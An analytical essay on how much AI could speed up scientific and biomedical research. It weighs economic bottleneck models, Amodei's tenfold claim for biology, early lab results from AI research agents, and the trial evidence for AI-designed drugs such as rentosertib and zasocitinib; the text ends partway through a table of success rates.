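Jones notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Computing power improved about 100 million-fold without a lasting increase in that growth rate, partly because people still have to decide what to compute. Self-driving cars show how slowly the last tasks can be automated. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a race for driverless vehicles more than twenty years ago, in 2005. Jones still expects AI to change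 the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Jones also raises the possibility that growth held steady at 2% because these inventions kept it from slowing. If so, AI might do no more than keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

### Moving money to the bottleneck

The calculations for software and remote work hold the other tasks fixed. In practice, a laboratory that no longer pays for analysis can spend the savings on experiments, and high prices for scarce inputs attract more money and workers. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this in a model of a research team with a fixed budget. When machines become infinitely productive at a share s of the spending, progress speeds up by a factor of

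(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 1/2, the speedup is the square of the earlier result. If thinking takes half the budget, progress becomes four times as fast instead of twice as fast, because making thinking free doubles the pace and doubling the money for experiments doubles it again. If thinking takes 80% of the budget, the gain is 25-fold, and at 95% it is 400-fold.

This changes how much of the work machines must take over. The table shows the share of spending that infinitely productive machines would need to cover to produce a tenfold gain.

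| σ | If money and people stay where they are | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 50% |

Benjamin Jones assumes that people account for two thirds of research spending and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1/2. He finds that making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, leaving equipment such as microscopes and accelerators unchanged, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. The gains are far larger if infinitely productive machines also take over human tasks, with a fourfold increase from automating a quarter of those tasks and a 225-fold increase from automating 90%.

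Even very clever machines would have to take over about half of the human tasks to produce a tenfold gain. If they took over 60%, they would also have to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, but at 80% about ten times would be enough. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than its brilliance, and millions of artificial geniuses that could do only a third of researchers' tasks would not bring a compressed century.

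Evidence from research teams gives some support for the value of 1/2. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated how the success of papers and patents depended on the people in each team, and found a σ of about 1/2 in the typical field. They compared teams of people, though, and machines may combine with people differently.

Benjamin Jones's formula probably overstates progress in the slow fields. It measures progress per dollar at fixed prices and assumes that twice the money buys twice as much of whatever is scarce. But buying more incubators does not make cells divide faster, and prices would rise if every laboratory tried to buy the same microscopes or recruit the same patients. For these inputs, the left column of the table may be more accurate for years.

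Jones and Tonetti's simulations produce slow growth paths even though they already let firms move labour and machines to wherever they are worth most. The ability to move resources is therefore not a reason to dismiss those paths either.

### Whether AI breaks the pattern

The calculations based on history assume that AI will replace human tasks somewhat as earlier machines did. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this. Earlier machines mostly did one job each, whereas AI systems can carry what they learn from one task to another. The data in Jones and Tonetti's study end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this difference.

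Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. By contrast, the blogger at Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. The blogger also expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

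Robots would remove many physical weak links, and the weak-link model doesn't rule out their arriving early. But the evidence that they will is thin, coming mainly from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks and a few demonstrations of robot dexterity. The forecast also depends on the assumption that physical tasks will follow the same pattern as cognitive ones. Manufacturers would also have to build the robots in large numbers.

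σ would still matter once human labour no longer limits output, because a shortage of electricity or minerals can limit output just as a shortage of electricians can. Bayesian Investor says σ would stop mattering at that point, but accepts that energy may become such a limit. If robots could expand the supply of power and raw materials, growth could still be extremely fast by historical standards, but σ would help to determine how fast.

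Treating σ as a constant may be a mistake. *AI and Scale* (2026) models automation by computer vision and projects that it will reach firms with 60% of US employment by 2035. In its model, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and later falls below it, so early gains from replacing people with AI could be a poor guide to later ones. This elasticity differs from the one between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, so the result does not directly contradict theirs.

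### Fast science in a slow economy

As the software example shows, a field that makes up a small part of the economy can advance enormously without much effect on GDP. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease might spare families years of misery and reduce their spending on care. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health or clean energy could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on economic growth.

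Forecasts of modest GDP growth are therefore weak evidence against Amodei's medical predictions. Benjamin Jones's model is more relevant because its outcome can be a new cancer drug or a longer life. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he expects much smaller gains in drug development than in pure mathematics or software design.

Health also has weak links, because the failure of a single organ can kill. Curing most cancers would extend lives only until heart disease, dementia or something else proved fatal. Doubling the human lifespan would require progress against nearly all of these causes of death.

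Smaller accelerations would still be valuable. Benjamin Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards about 50 times higher in 150 years. That falls far short of a compressed century but is roughly equivalent to three industrial revolutions.

### What would narrow the disagreement

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists and AI researchers differ largely because economists take weak links more seriously. Survey evidence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Bayesian Investor, however, attributes nearly all of the dispute with Jones and Tonetti to disagreement over when capable robots will arrive.

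Both assumptions matter, and so does the time it takes to move resources. Someone who expects machines to do 95% of research tasks by 2030 and laboratories to expand quickly can forecast a huge acceleration even with a σ of 1/2. If machines can do only half the tasks and equipment is fixed, the same σ allows only a doubling.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the uncertainty by modelling modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

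It would help if researchers in each field recorded which steps determine when a project finishes, how long those steps take, and which of them AI can already do. These will vary within a project as well as between fields. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find that AI tools help more with designing things, as AlphaFold does, than with coming up with questions, and that the opportunities for using them in data-rich biology differ from those in physics.

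AI's share of research budgets offers another test of σ, though it is hard to interpret. If the share falls as AI gets cheaper, as happened with computers in the wider economy, that would suggest a low σ. A rising share could mean that AI substitutes easily for other inputs, or only that it has taken over more tasks.

Ordinary AI benchmarks can mislead here because they usually average scores across tasks. If an AI is 100 times as productive as a person at one task and only equal at another, the average is about 50. But a project that needs equal amounts of both, one after the other, goes only about twice as fast. Benjamin Jones proposes benchmarks that divide a real research project into tasks, compare the cost and success of people and AI at each, and then vary the inputs to see how the final result changes. PaperBench, a 2025 test based on replicating 20 machine-learning papers, already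 divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. A laboratory version could give some teams far more AI and others far more equipment, then compare how much sooner each team reached a usable result.

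## Speeding up laboratory research in biology

Amodei bases his tenfold figure for biology on his view that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. CRISPR, for example, lets researchers edit a chosen gene in a living organism. He argues that with many more talented and creative researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and that most other advances in biology and medicine would follow from them.

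He gives several reasons to think a shortage of ingenuity holds these discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. They often begin as small side projects, so large budgets don't seem essential. Most do not depend on one another, so a large enough group could pursue many at once.

Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because experiments and new instruments rarely work the first time and each attempt takes time. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because much of the work could run in parallel.

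### Whether the discoveries could have come sooner

Amodei estimates that one discovery a year drives half of progress in biology, but there is no obvious way to measure this. If new tools account for half of progress and the other half carries on as before, ten times as many tools would make biology only 5.5 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require the other half to accelerate too, which it probably would to some extent, but with a delay. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023, eleven years after the experiment that showed how to use CRISPR for editing. A tool invented in year six of a compressed decade would have little time to lead to any medicine.

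CRISPR is also Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late. He writes that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. For most of that time, however, they did not know that it was part of an immune system. In 1987, researchers in Japan found a strange set of repeats in the DNA of a bacterium but did not know what the repeats were for. Other groups reported in 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see partly because laboratories had by then sequenced many more genomes. Experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007, and the editing method followed in 2012.

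About five years passed between learning what CRISPR did and putting it to use. Better thinking might also have shortened the time it took to learn what CRISPR did, but for much of that time the data that revealed the answer did not exist. In 1987 there were plenty of other oddities in bacterial DNA, most of which never led to anything, and nobody could have known which one was worth a career of study. AI could follow up far more of them than people can, but it would still need experiments to find out which ones mattered.

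The other premises have similar problems. Scientists who make one great discovery attract money, equipment and the best students, which help them make the next, so repeated success is not purely a sign of skill. To learn whether small side projects do better than large ones, we would have to count the side projects that failed. Amodei also mentions discoveries that stalled because other scientists would not support them, as happened with mRNA vaccines, but in those cases somebody already had the idea. An AI that needs no salary could keep working on an unfashionable idea longer than most people could, but only until the work needed a laboratory.

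The premise about parallel work seems to me logically the strongest, since neither CRISPR nor AlphaFold was needed to invent the other, though both relied on large collections of DNA sequences. Running hundreds of such projects at once would take hundreds of laboratories. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and his reasons support a substantial speed-up better than they support that particular number.

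### Taking a research project apart

A more cautious method is to divide an ordinary project into tasks and estimate how much faster each could go. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) use nine tasks: reviewing the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and getting it published. They count running the experiment as physical work and the other eight as cognitive.

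They found 20 measurements or estimates of speed-ups in 16 publications. Some examples:

| Task | Usual time | Time with AI or automation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300-fold |
| Finding which genes differ in activity between samples | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes | 120–140-fold |
| A complete computer-only research project | 7–14 weeks | 8 hours | 150–300-fold |
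| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7-fold |
| Engineering a protein | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2-fold |
| Running 688 chemical experiments | about 344 days | 8 days | about 40-fold |

Most of the figures were either below threefold or very high, with little in between. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore chose two scenarios. In the first, which they consider achievable with current systems, physical and cognitive work both go twice as fast. In the second, an upper estimate for future systems, physical work goes 25 times as fast and cognitive work 100 times as fast.

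The upper estimates come from narrow tasks under good conditions, and some measure the wrong thing for this purpose. The chemistry system in the last row handled 16 samples at once and worked around the clock. If it ran full batches back to back, each batch took about four and a half hours, roughly as long as a chemist would need for a single experiment. Nearly all of the fortyfold gain therefore came from running many experiments in parallel, which greatly helps a chemist who wants to test 688 compounds but doesn't help one who must see each result before choosing the next experiment.

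Hebenstreit and colleagues add a third category, time that nobody can compress, such as the weeks a tumour takes to grow in a mouse. Suppose that a five-year project consists of 50% cognitive work, 40% physical work and 10% waiting of this kind, one after another. The partial speed-up formula from the previous section gives these results:

| Cognitive work | Physical work | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
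|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 33 months | 1.8-fold |
| 100 times as fast | unchanged | 30 months | 2-fold |
| 100 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 18 months | 3.3-fold |
| 100 times as fast | 25 times as fast | 7 months | 8.3-fold |

In the bottom row, six of the seven months are spent waiting, so even if the work took no time, the project would be only ten times as fast as the original. Most of the gain also depends on speeding up the physical work, because faster thinking alone only halves the length of the project.

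Some of the waiting could be shortened. To copy a piece of DNA, biologists usually grow it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that divides about every 20 minutes. McCarty points to *Vibrio natriegens*, which doubles in under ten. Researchers might also learn to copy the DNA without any living cells. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out changes like these, as well as the replacement of experiments by simulation, and estimate only how much AI could speed up the methods biologists use now. Amodei is counting on AI to invent new methods, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to, but the narrower one is supported by data.

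### What senior researchers doubted

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the upper estimates with projects they had led. These projects had lasted six years on average, and cognitive tasks took up 73% of the time. Seven of the eight thought the estimates were too high for forming hypotheses, and the same number thought so for running experiments. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought the estimates were too high there too. One researcher pointed out that the time needed to draw blood from 200 people can't be shortened. Another had needed to wait three months after a treatment to measure an effect.

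They found large speed-ups more plausible for paperwork. Four of seven thought a hundredfold speed-up was plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing papers, and three of eight for publication. Eight people is a small group, and running a good laboratory does not make someone good at forecasting AI. Still, their answers fit the figures on administrative delay. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Most of the 17 weeks is spent waiting for a busy person to start, whereas a machine could start immediately if journals were willing to rely on it.

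This willingness is a large assumption. All eight researchers expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit the pace at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, depending on the study. For approval to be a hundred times as fast, committees would have to decide within a day and a half.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, is far more pessimistic. He supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, so doing them a hundred times faster would save less than 5%. This is compatible with the 73% above, which also includes data analysis, writing and publication. The eight researchers likewise ranked reading the literature among the least time-consuming tasks. AI could therefore save a lot of time if it also analysed data and wrote, rather than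 only reading and forming hypotheses.

Blekhman adds that a grant, if it comes at all, takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, a delay the nine tasks leave out. Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate that at the upper rates, a three-year project with three months of fixed waiting would take 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. If a year of waiting for money is added to both versions, the gain drops to about threefold. Researchers apply for the next grant while they work on the current one, so the gain would drop less than this. But a laboratory that finished its projects ten times as fast would presumably need new money ten times as often.

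### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold is the best argument against all this caution. In a year, it predicted protein shapes that laboratories would have needed decades to find. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein can stick to. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take a doctoral student years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids.

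Transformer, a publication about AI, gives three reasons why this problem suited a machine so well. The program learned from measured protein shapes that biologists had already collected in a clean, standard format in the Protein Data Bank. It always had to produce the same kind of answer, a three-dimensional shape. Scientists also knew how to check the answers, and since 1994 they had held a regular contest in which teams predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

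Cancer research has none of these advantages. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and there is no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank for it. A treatment could be a pill, a vaccine or living cells. To test it, doctors have to treat patients and see how long they live.

The missing data are also hard to collect. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, as Transformer explains, so a tumour sample shows one moment and not how the tumour became resistant to a drug. Researchers can watch tumour cells in a dish for longer, but the dish leaves out the cancer's interactions with the rest of the body. For example, before a breast cancer spreads, it sends proteins through the blood that prepare other organs for its arrival. Researchers can't simulate these interactions the way forecasters simulate the atmosphere, because nobody has equations for them.

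Even single cells are poorly understood. McCarty notes that *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function is unknown. Researchers cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene moved into *E. coli* will produce a working protein. In mammals, the same change can have different outcomes in different animals. When researchers deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal, possibly because related proteins took over its role.

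Existing data can fill only some of these gaps. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted in Transformer, doubts that anyone can clean up and sort drug companies' piles of old results. Health records show only correlations, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that these cannot reliably predict what a new treatment will do.

Other data problems are fairly easy to fix. Luebbert and her colleagues asked AI agents to fetch genetic sequences from a public database of viruses, and even the strongest models made too many mistakes for serious use. Once the team gave them a tool built for the task, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Such tools help with existing measurements. To get new ones, biotechnology companies have begun running large numbers of experiments purely to produce training data, and the investor Jory Bell told Transformer that he now favours companies with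 a new way to produce it.

### How AI research agents work

AlphaFold does one job, but a research agent can take on most of the cognitive tasks in a project because it is a language model that can search papers, write and run code, and operate scientific software over many steps. Developers usually combine several agents. Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, uses two agents called Crow and Falcon to search the literature and a third, Finch, to analyse laboratory data, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

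Given a disease, Robin reads about its causes, picks a process in the body that might be worth changing, and suggests a laboratory test for that process. It then proposes and ranks drugs. People run the experiment, Finch analyses the data, and Robin uses the results to suggest the next experiment or a better drug.

Google's Co-Scientist focuses mainly on developing hypotheses. Some of its agents propose ideas and others criticise them. The ideas then compete in a tournament, and the winners go through further rounds of revision. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (*Nature*, May 2026) reports that hypotheses kept improving as the system used more computing power. However, this improvement was measured by automated evaluations, and a hypothesis that scores well in them can still fail in laboratory experiments.

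In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that real tests in biology are slow, expensive and only partly informative. She describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still often anecdotal.

Agents can already design experiments well in routine cases. Biomni, an agent from Stanford University, wrote instructions for ten DNA-copying tasks, and experts rated them about 4.5 out of 5, about as high as those written by human experts and higher than those written by trainees. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that a DNA synthesis laboratory followed one set of instructions and obtained the right sequence.

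### The first laboratory tests

Co-Scientist's developers tested it on three problems. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system proposed drugs that doctors already use for other conditions. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), cancer specialists reviewed the proposals and chose which to test, and some of the drugs inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. The specialists deserve part of the credit, since nobody knows how the proposals they rejected would have done.

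In the liver study, Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He asked Co-Scientist for three and chose two himself, mainly because they featured prominently in the literature. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that his two had no benefit in living human liver cells, while drugs that Co-Scientist had suggested reduced the scarring. The result is encouraging, but a comparison of five drugs and one geneticist is weak evidence of how often the AI would choose better drugs than a human expert.

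In the third test, Co-Scientist proposed an explanation for how antibiotic resistance genes spread between bacteria, and it matched one that a research team had already reached through years of experiments. This shows that the system can reason its way to a correct answer, although the experiments were still needed to confirm it.

FutureHouse used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, and picked ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for another eye condition. The drug worked in cells. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment, and its analysis of the data suggested that a gene called ABCA1 partly explained the effect. Robin also found a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse (2025) says that, to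 its knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before, and that further tests used cells grown from human donors.

People did all of the laboratory work and changed Robin's plan. A reader pointed out in a comment under Blekhman's essay that the plan specified fresh retinal cells and natural debris, but the laboratory first used a standard cell line and plastic beads, which were quicker to get.

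Some people online called the idea of using ripasudil obvious in retrospect. The FutureHouse team replied that it knew of nobody else who had proposed that class of drugs for this disease, but agreed that the finding was not a bold leap like the one an AI once made in the game of Go, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. The critics may be making the same mistake as people who think CRISPR should have arrived in 1990. An idea that many people could have had but nobody tested is still useful, and perhaps AI will produce this kind most often at first.

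By then, neither system's drugs had progressed beyond tests on cells in a dish as treatments for these diseases, and Nature Asia notes that the leukaemia candidates need rigorous further testing. *Nature* published both papers at least a year after the systems' developers first released the work, so they describe what AI could do in early 2025.

### Stronger results in 2026

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives the clearest measurements of a newer system. Anthropic asked its Claude models to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Many medicines begin to work by attaching to a target in this way. People picked the targets, wrote a very long prompt and approved requests for network access. Claude did the rest of the design work, mostly by running protein-design programs that anyone can use. Two outside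 companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets with usable results. The success rate per design was between 23% and 35%, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The typical rate comes from other people's campaigns against a different mix of targets, so a fairer comparison is the protein RBX1, for which Adaptyv Bio had already held a public competition. For RBX1, 40% of one model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the competitors'. All 90 designs failed against a smooth bacterial protein that gives a binder little to hold on to.

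This is impressive as automation of skilled work. Designing binders for a single target has often taken a specialist weeks or months, while Claude worked on more than a dozen targets at once in 48 hours. But the laboratory tests still take weeks. If design used to take six weeks and testing takes four, a round of work shrinks from ten weeks to a little over four. Anthropic says finding a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug, and small binders like these are not a standard type of medicine.

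A second experiment in the same post shows how AI could save time by reducing waiting. Claude analysed a chemical sample from a laboratory's raw files and wrote a report within 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, and the sample had spent most of that time in a queue. Staff needed only about two minutes of hands-on work to process each spectrum of the main type.

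The discovery most relevant to Amodei's argument came in September 2026. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One belongs to a previously unknown family, found in very large viruses that infect bacteria. A row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, lies next to the enzyme's gene.

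Ordinary search software looks for features that a programmer has specified in advance, and nobody had specified these repeats. Claude spotted them by reading the DNA directly. Anthropic's scientists had chosen the type of enzyme and, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), given "only high-level direction". During an infection, the repeats are copied into RNA in large amounts and as separate pieces, which suggests that they have a function.

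Nobody knows what the new enzyme system does, so its practical use is unclear, as Bassi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*. Bassi also notes that the comparison with CRISPR has caused some controversy. The comparison seems fair to me if it means CRISPR as it stood in 1987, when biologists had found strange repeats and could not explain them. They took 18 years to find the first good clue to the repeats' purpose. Amodei's argument implies that AI could cut this to perhaps two years. So far, Claude has shown that it can notice such oddities on a scale that no human team could match, and Anthropic has built its own laboratory to work on the slower task of explaining them.

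### The limits of robots at the bench

The more ambitious estimates depend on robots taking over much of the physical work, as they did in one recent case. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combines language models with a laboratory robot called Eve. The system, an early example of a self-driving laboratory in biology, chose questions about brewer's yeast, designed experiments and interpreted the results with little human help. But yeast is among the easiest organisms to work with, because it grows quickly and a machine can handle it as a liquid.

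McCarty quotes a harder case from Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse. One of Rodriques's projects kept failing, and his laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To catch this, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there. Until robots can do that, Rodriques expects people to stay closely involved.

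Industrial robots mostly repeat fixed movements, whereas biologists constantly adjust to faint signals, such as the slight resistance they feel when an electrode is in the wrong place, and have to hold wriggling mouse pups. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the biotechnology company NewLimit, told the publication Transformer that engineers still cannot reproduce anything like the human hand. Transformer expects machines with this sort of skill to take years, if not decades, to develop. They may arrive sooner if AI also speeds up robotics.

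Automated laboratories have drawbacks even for work that suits them. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that scientists who use them remotely find it hard to work out what went wrong. The equipment is also poorly suited to exploratory research that keeps changing direction, and setting it up is too expensive to make much sense for an experiment that will be run only twice.

Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time on the rest, Capable built its own mouse facility, got its experimental protocols approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby.

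## AI-designed drugs and their results in patients

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. But more than a hundred such drugs had entered human trials, and a few had gone far enough to show whether they help patients.

### What AI does before human trials

Drug developers use AI to choose a drug target, design a molecule that acts on it, and predict how the body will handle that molecule. To choose a target, software combines measurements of diseased tissue with papers, patents and trial records, then ranks proteins by how likely they are to drive the disease. To design a molecule, it generates possible structures and scores how well each would fit the target. It also predicts properties such as how well the molecule dissolves and how fast the liver breaks it down, because a molecule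 that binds its target perfectly in a test tube can still be useless if it breaks down within minutes in the body.

Choosing a target takes no standard amount of time, since a company may start with a protein that academics have studied for decades. Designing the molecule overlaps with predicting its fate in the body, because chemists repeatedly change and test the molecule. Published timings therefore mostly cover the whole period from target to preclinical candidate, the molecule that a company picks for its final safety tests in animals. Insilico Medicine (2026), a drug company that builds its own AI tools, says this usually takes 2.5 to 4 years but that it averages 12 to 18 months, making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

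These figures compare a company's own projects with an industry average, and the company chooses which projects to take on. An easy target would shorten the work with or without AI. Still, a saving of a year or more seems plausible, and Insilico has documented one case in unusual detail.

### How Insilico found rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years. The two main approved drugs slow the damage but do not reverse it.

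*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software picked the target. The software analysed tissue data from IPF patients, networks of interacting proteins, and the text of papers and grant applications. People had already narrowed the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that often make good drug targets, and asked for ones that were fairly new to the field and that a small molecule could block. The software ranked the kinase TNIK first. Biologists had linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a treatment target for IPF.

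Insilico tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict the targets that drug companies took up later. This is a sensible test of whether the software can predict which targets companies will pursue, but most of the targets they pursue fail in patients.

A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape other scientists had already measured. The first ones stuck tightly to the enzyme, but they dissolved poorly, liver enzymes cleared them quickly, and they could have interfered with other medicines. Further rounds of design and testing dealt with these problems and produced rentosertib. The work took about 18 months from target to candidate, compared with a typical 3 to 5 years according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. Insilico began testing the drug in people about 30 months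 after starting the project. *AI in Drug Discovery* puts the usual time from target to Phase I at 3 to 6 years.

Rentosertib inhibits TNIK more strongly than any other kinase the team tested. At somewhat higher concentrations it also inhibits others, several of which help cause scarring. So even if the drug works, it may not be clear that the software was right about TNIK.

### Rentosertib in patients

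Insilico first tested the drug's safety in healthy volunteers, including 78 in the main Phase I trial. In June 2023 it began enrolling patients in a small Phase II trial. Doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 people with IPF either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which falls as the disease advances.

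Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients who took the highest dose once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo. *TechBio 3.0* gives about 80 mL as the smallest change that matters to patients.

With groups this small, the result is very uncertain. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the high dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. The difference between the groups, calculated roughly from these intervals, is 119 mL, with a range of about −10 to 250 mL. That range narrowly includes zero, so chance alone could explain the difference. The measurement is also noisy. In two patients, lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment.

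More encouragingly, the effect grew with the dose. Blood levels of a protein involved in making collagen, a main ingredient of scar tissue, fell most in the high-dose group and tended to fall furthest in the patients whose lungs improved most. The trial was mainly meant to test safety, and it succeeded by that standard. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, though *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

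Insilico then skipped the larger Phase II trial that would normally come next and went straight to Phase III in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This saves time but raises the risk that the most expensive trial will fail. Several other IPF drugs have failed in late trials over the past decade. The first Phase III patient received a dose in September 2026. Doctors plan to give about 320 people at 47 centres either rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry.

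Design took up little of the total time. Choosing the target and finding a candidate took 18 months. The last patient finished Phase II in August 2024, the first Phase III dose came 25 months later, and the Phase III results should take another 37 months. Even if the design work had taken no time, those results would not arrive until 2028.

### Why people dispute the label

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval, but the case for calling it AI-discovered is weaker. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on immune signals. Researchers did not need AI to identify TYK2 as a target. The biotechnology company Nimbus had worked on TYK2 drugs for a decade, according to BioPharma Dive, and the FDA approved another company's TYK2 pill, deucravacitinib, in September 2022.

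AI may have helped more with designing the molecule. Nimbus worked with Schrödinger, whose software uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will fit into a pocket on an enzyme. Nimbus combined these simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, an executive at Takeda, the Japanese company that now owns the drug, described this as AI-assisted design. But Peter Tummino, who heads research at Nimbus, told PharmaVoice that the company identified the compound in 2020 and that he would not call it the first AI-approved drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. In LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), Nimbus describes itself as a drug discovery company that adopts useful technologies and has never set out to invent them.

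Whether or not zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, its careful design seems to have worked. In laboratory tests, its selectivity for TYK2 over JAK1, a related enzyme that it should leave alone, was about 1.7 million to one, compared with 87 to one for deucravacitinib. Takeda then compared the two pills directly in a Phase III trial. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that after 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. A better molecule can therefore greatly improve results when the target is already known to be right. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

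Disagreements over what counts as an "AI-discovered" drug affect the statistics as well as the publicity. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies use the term both for drugs that AI helped with at one step and for drugs that it worked on throughout. Much of the data on results also comes from the companies, which have little reason to publicise failures.

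### Success rates so far

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of trial results for drugs from AI companies. They found 75 that had entered human trials since 2015, including vaccines and older drugs tested for new uses. Success rates were 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. Two newer counts cover different groups of drugs.

| Count | Drugs included | Phase I | Phase II |
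|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024 | 75 drugs from AI companies | 21 of 24 succeeded | 4 of 10 succeeded |
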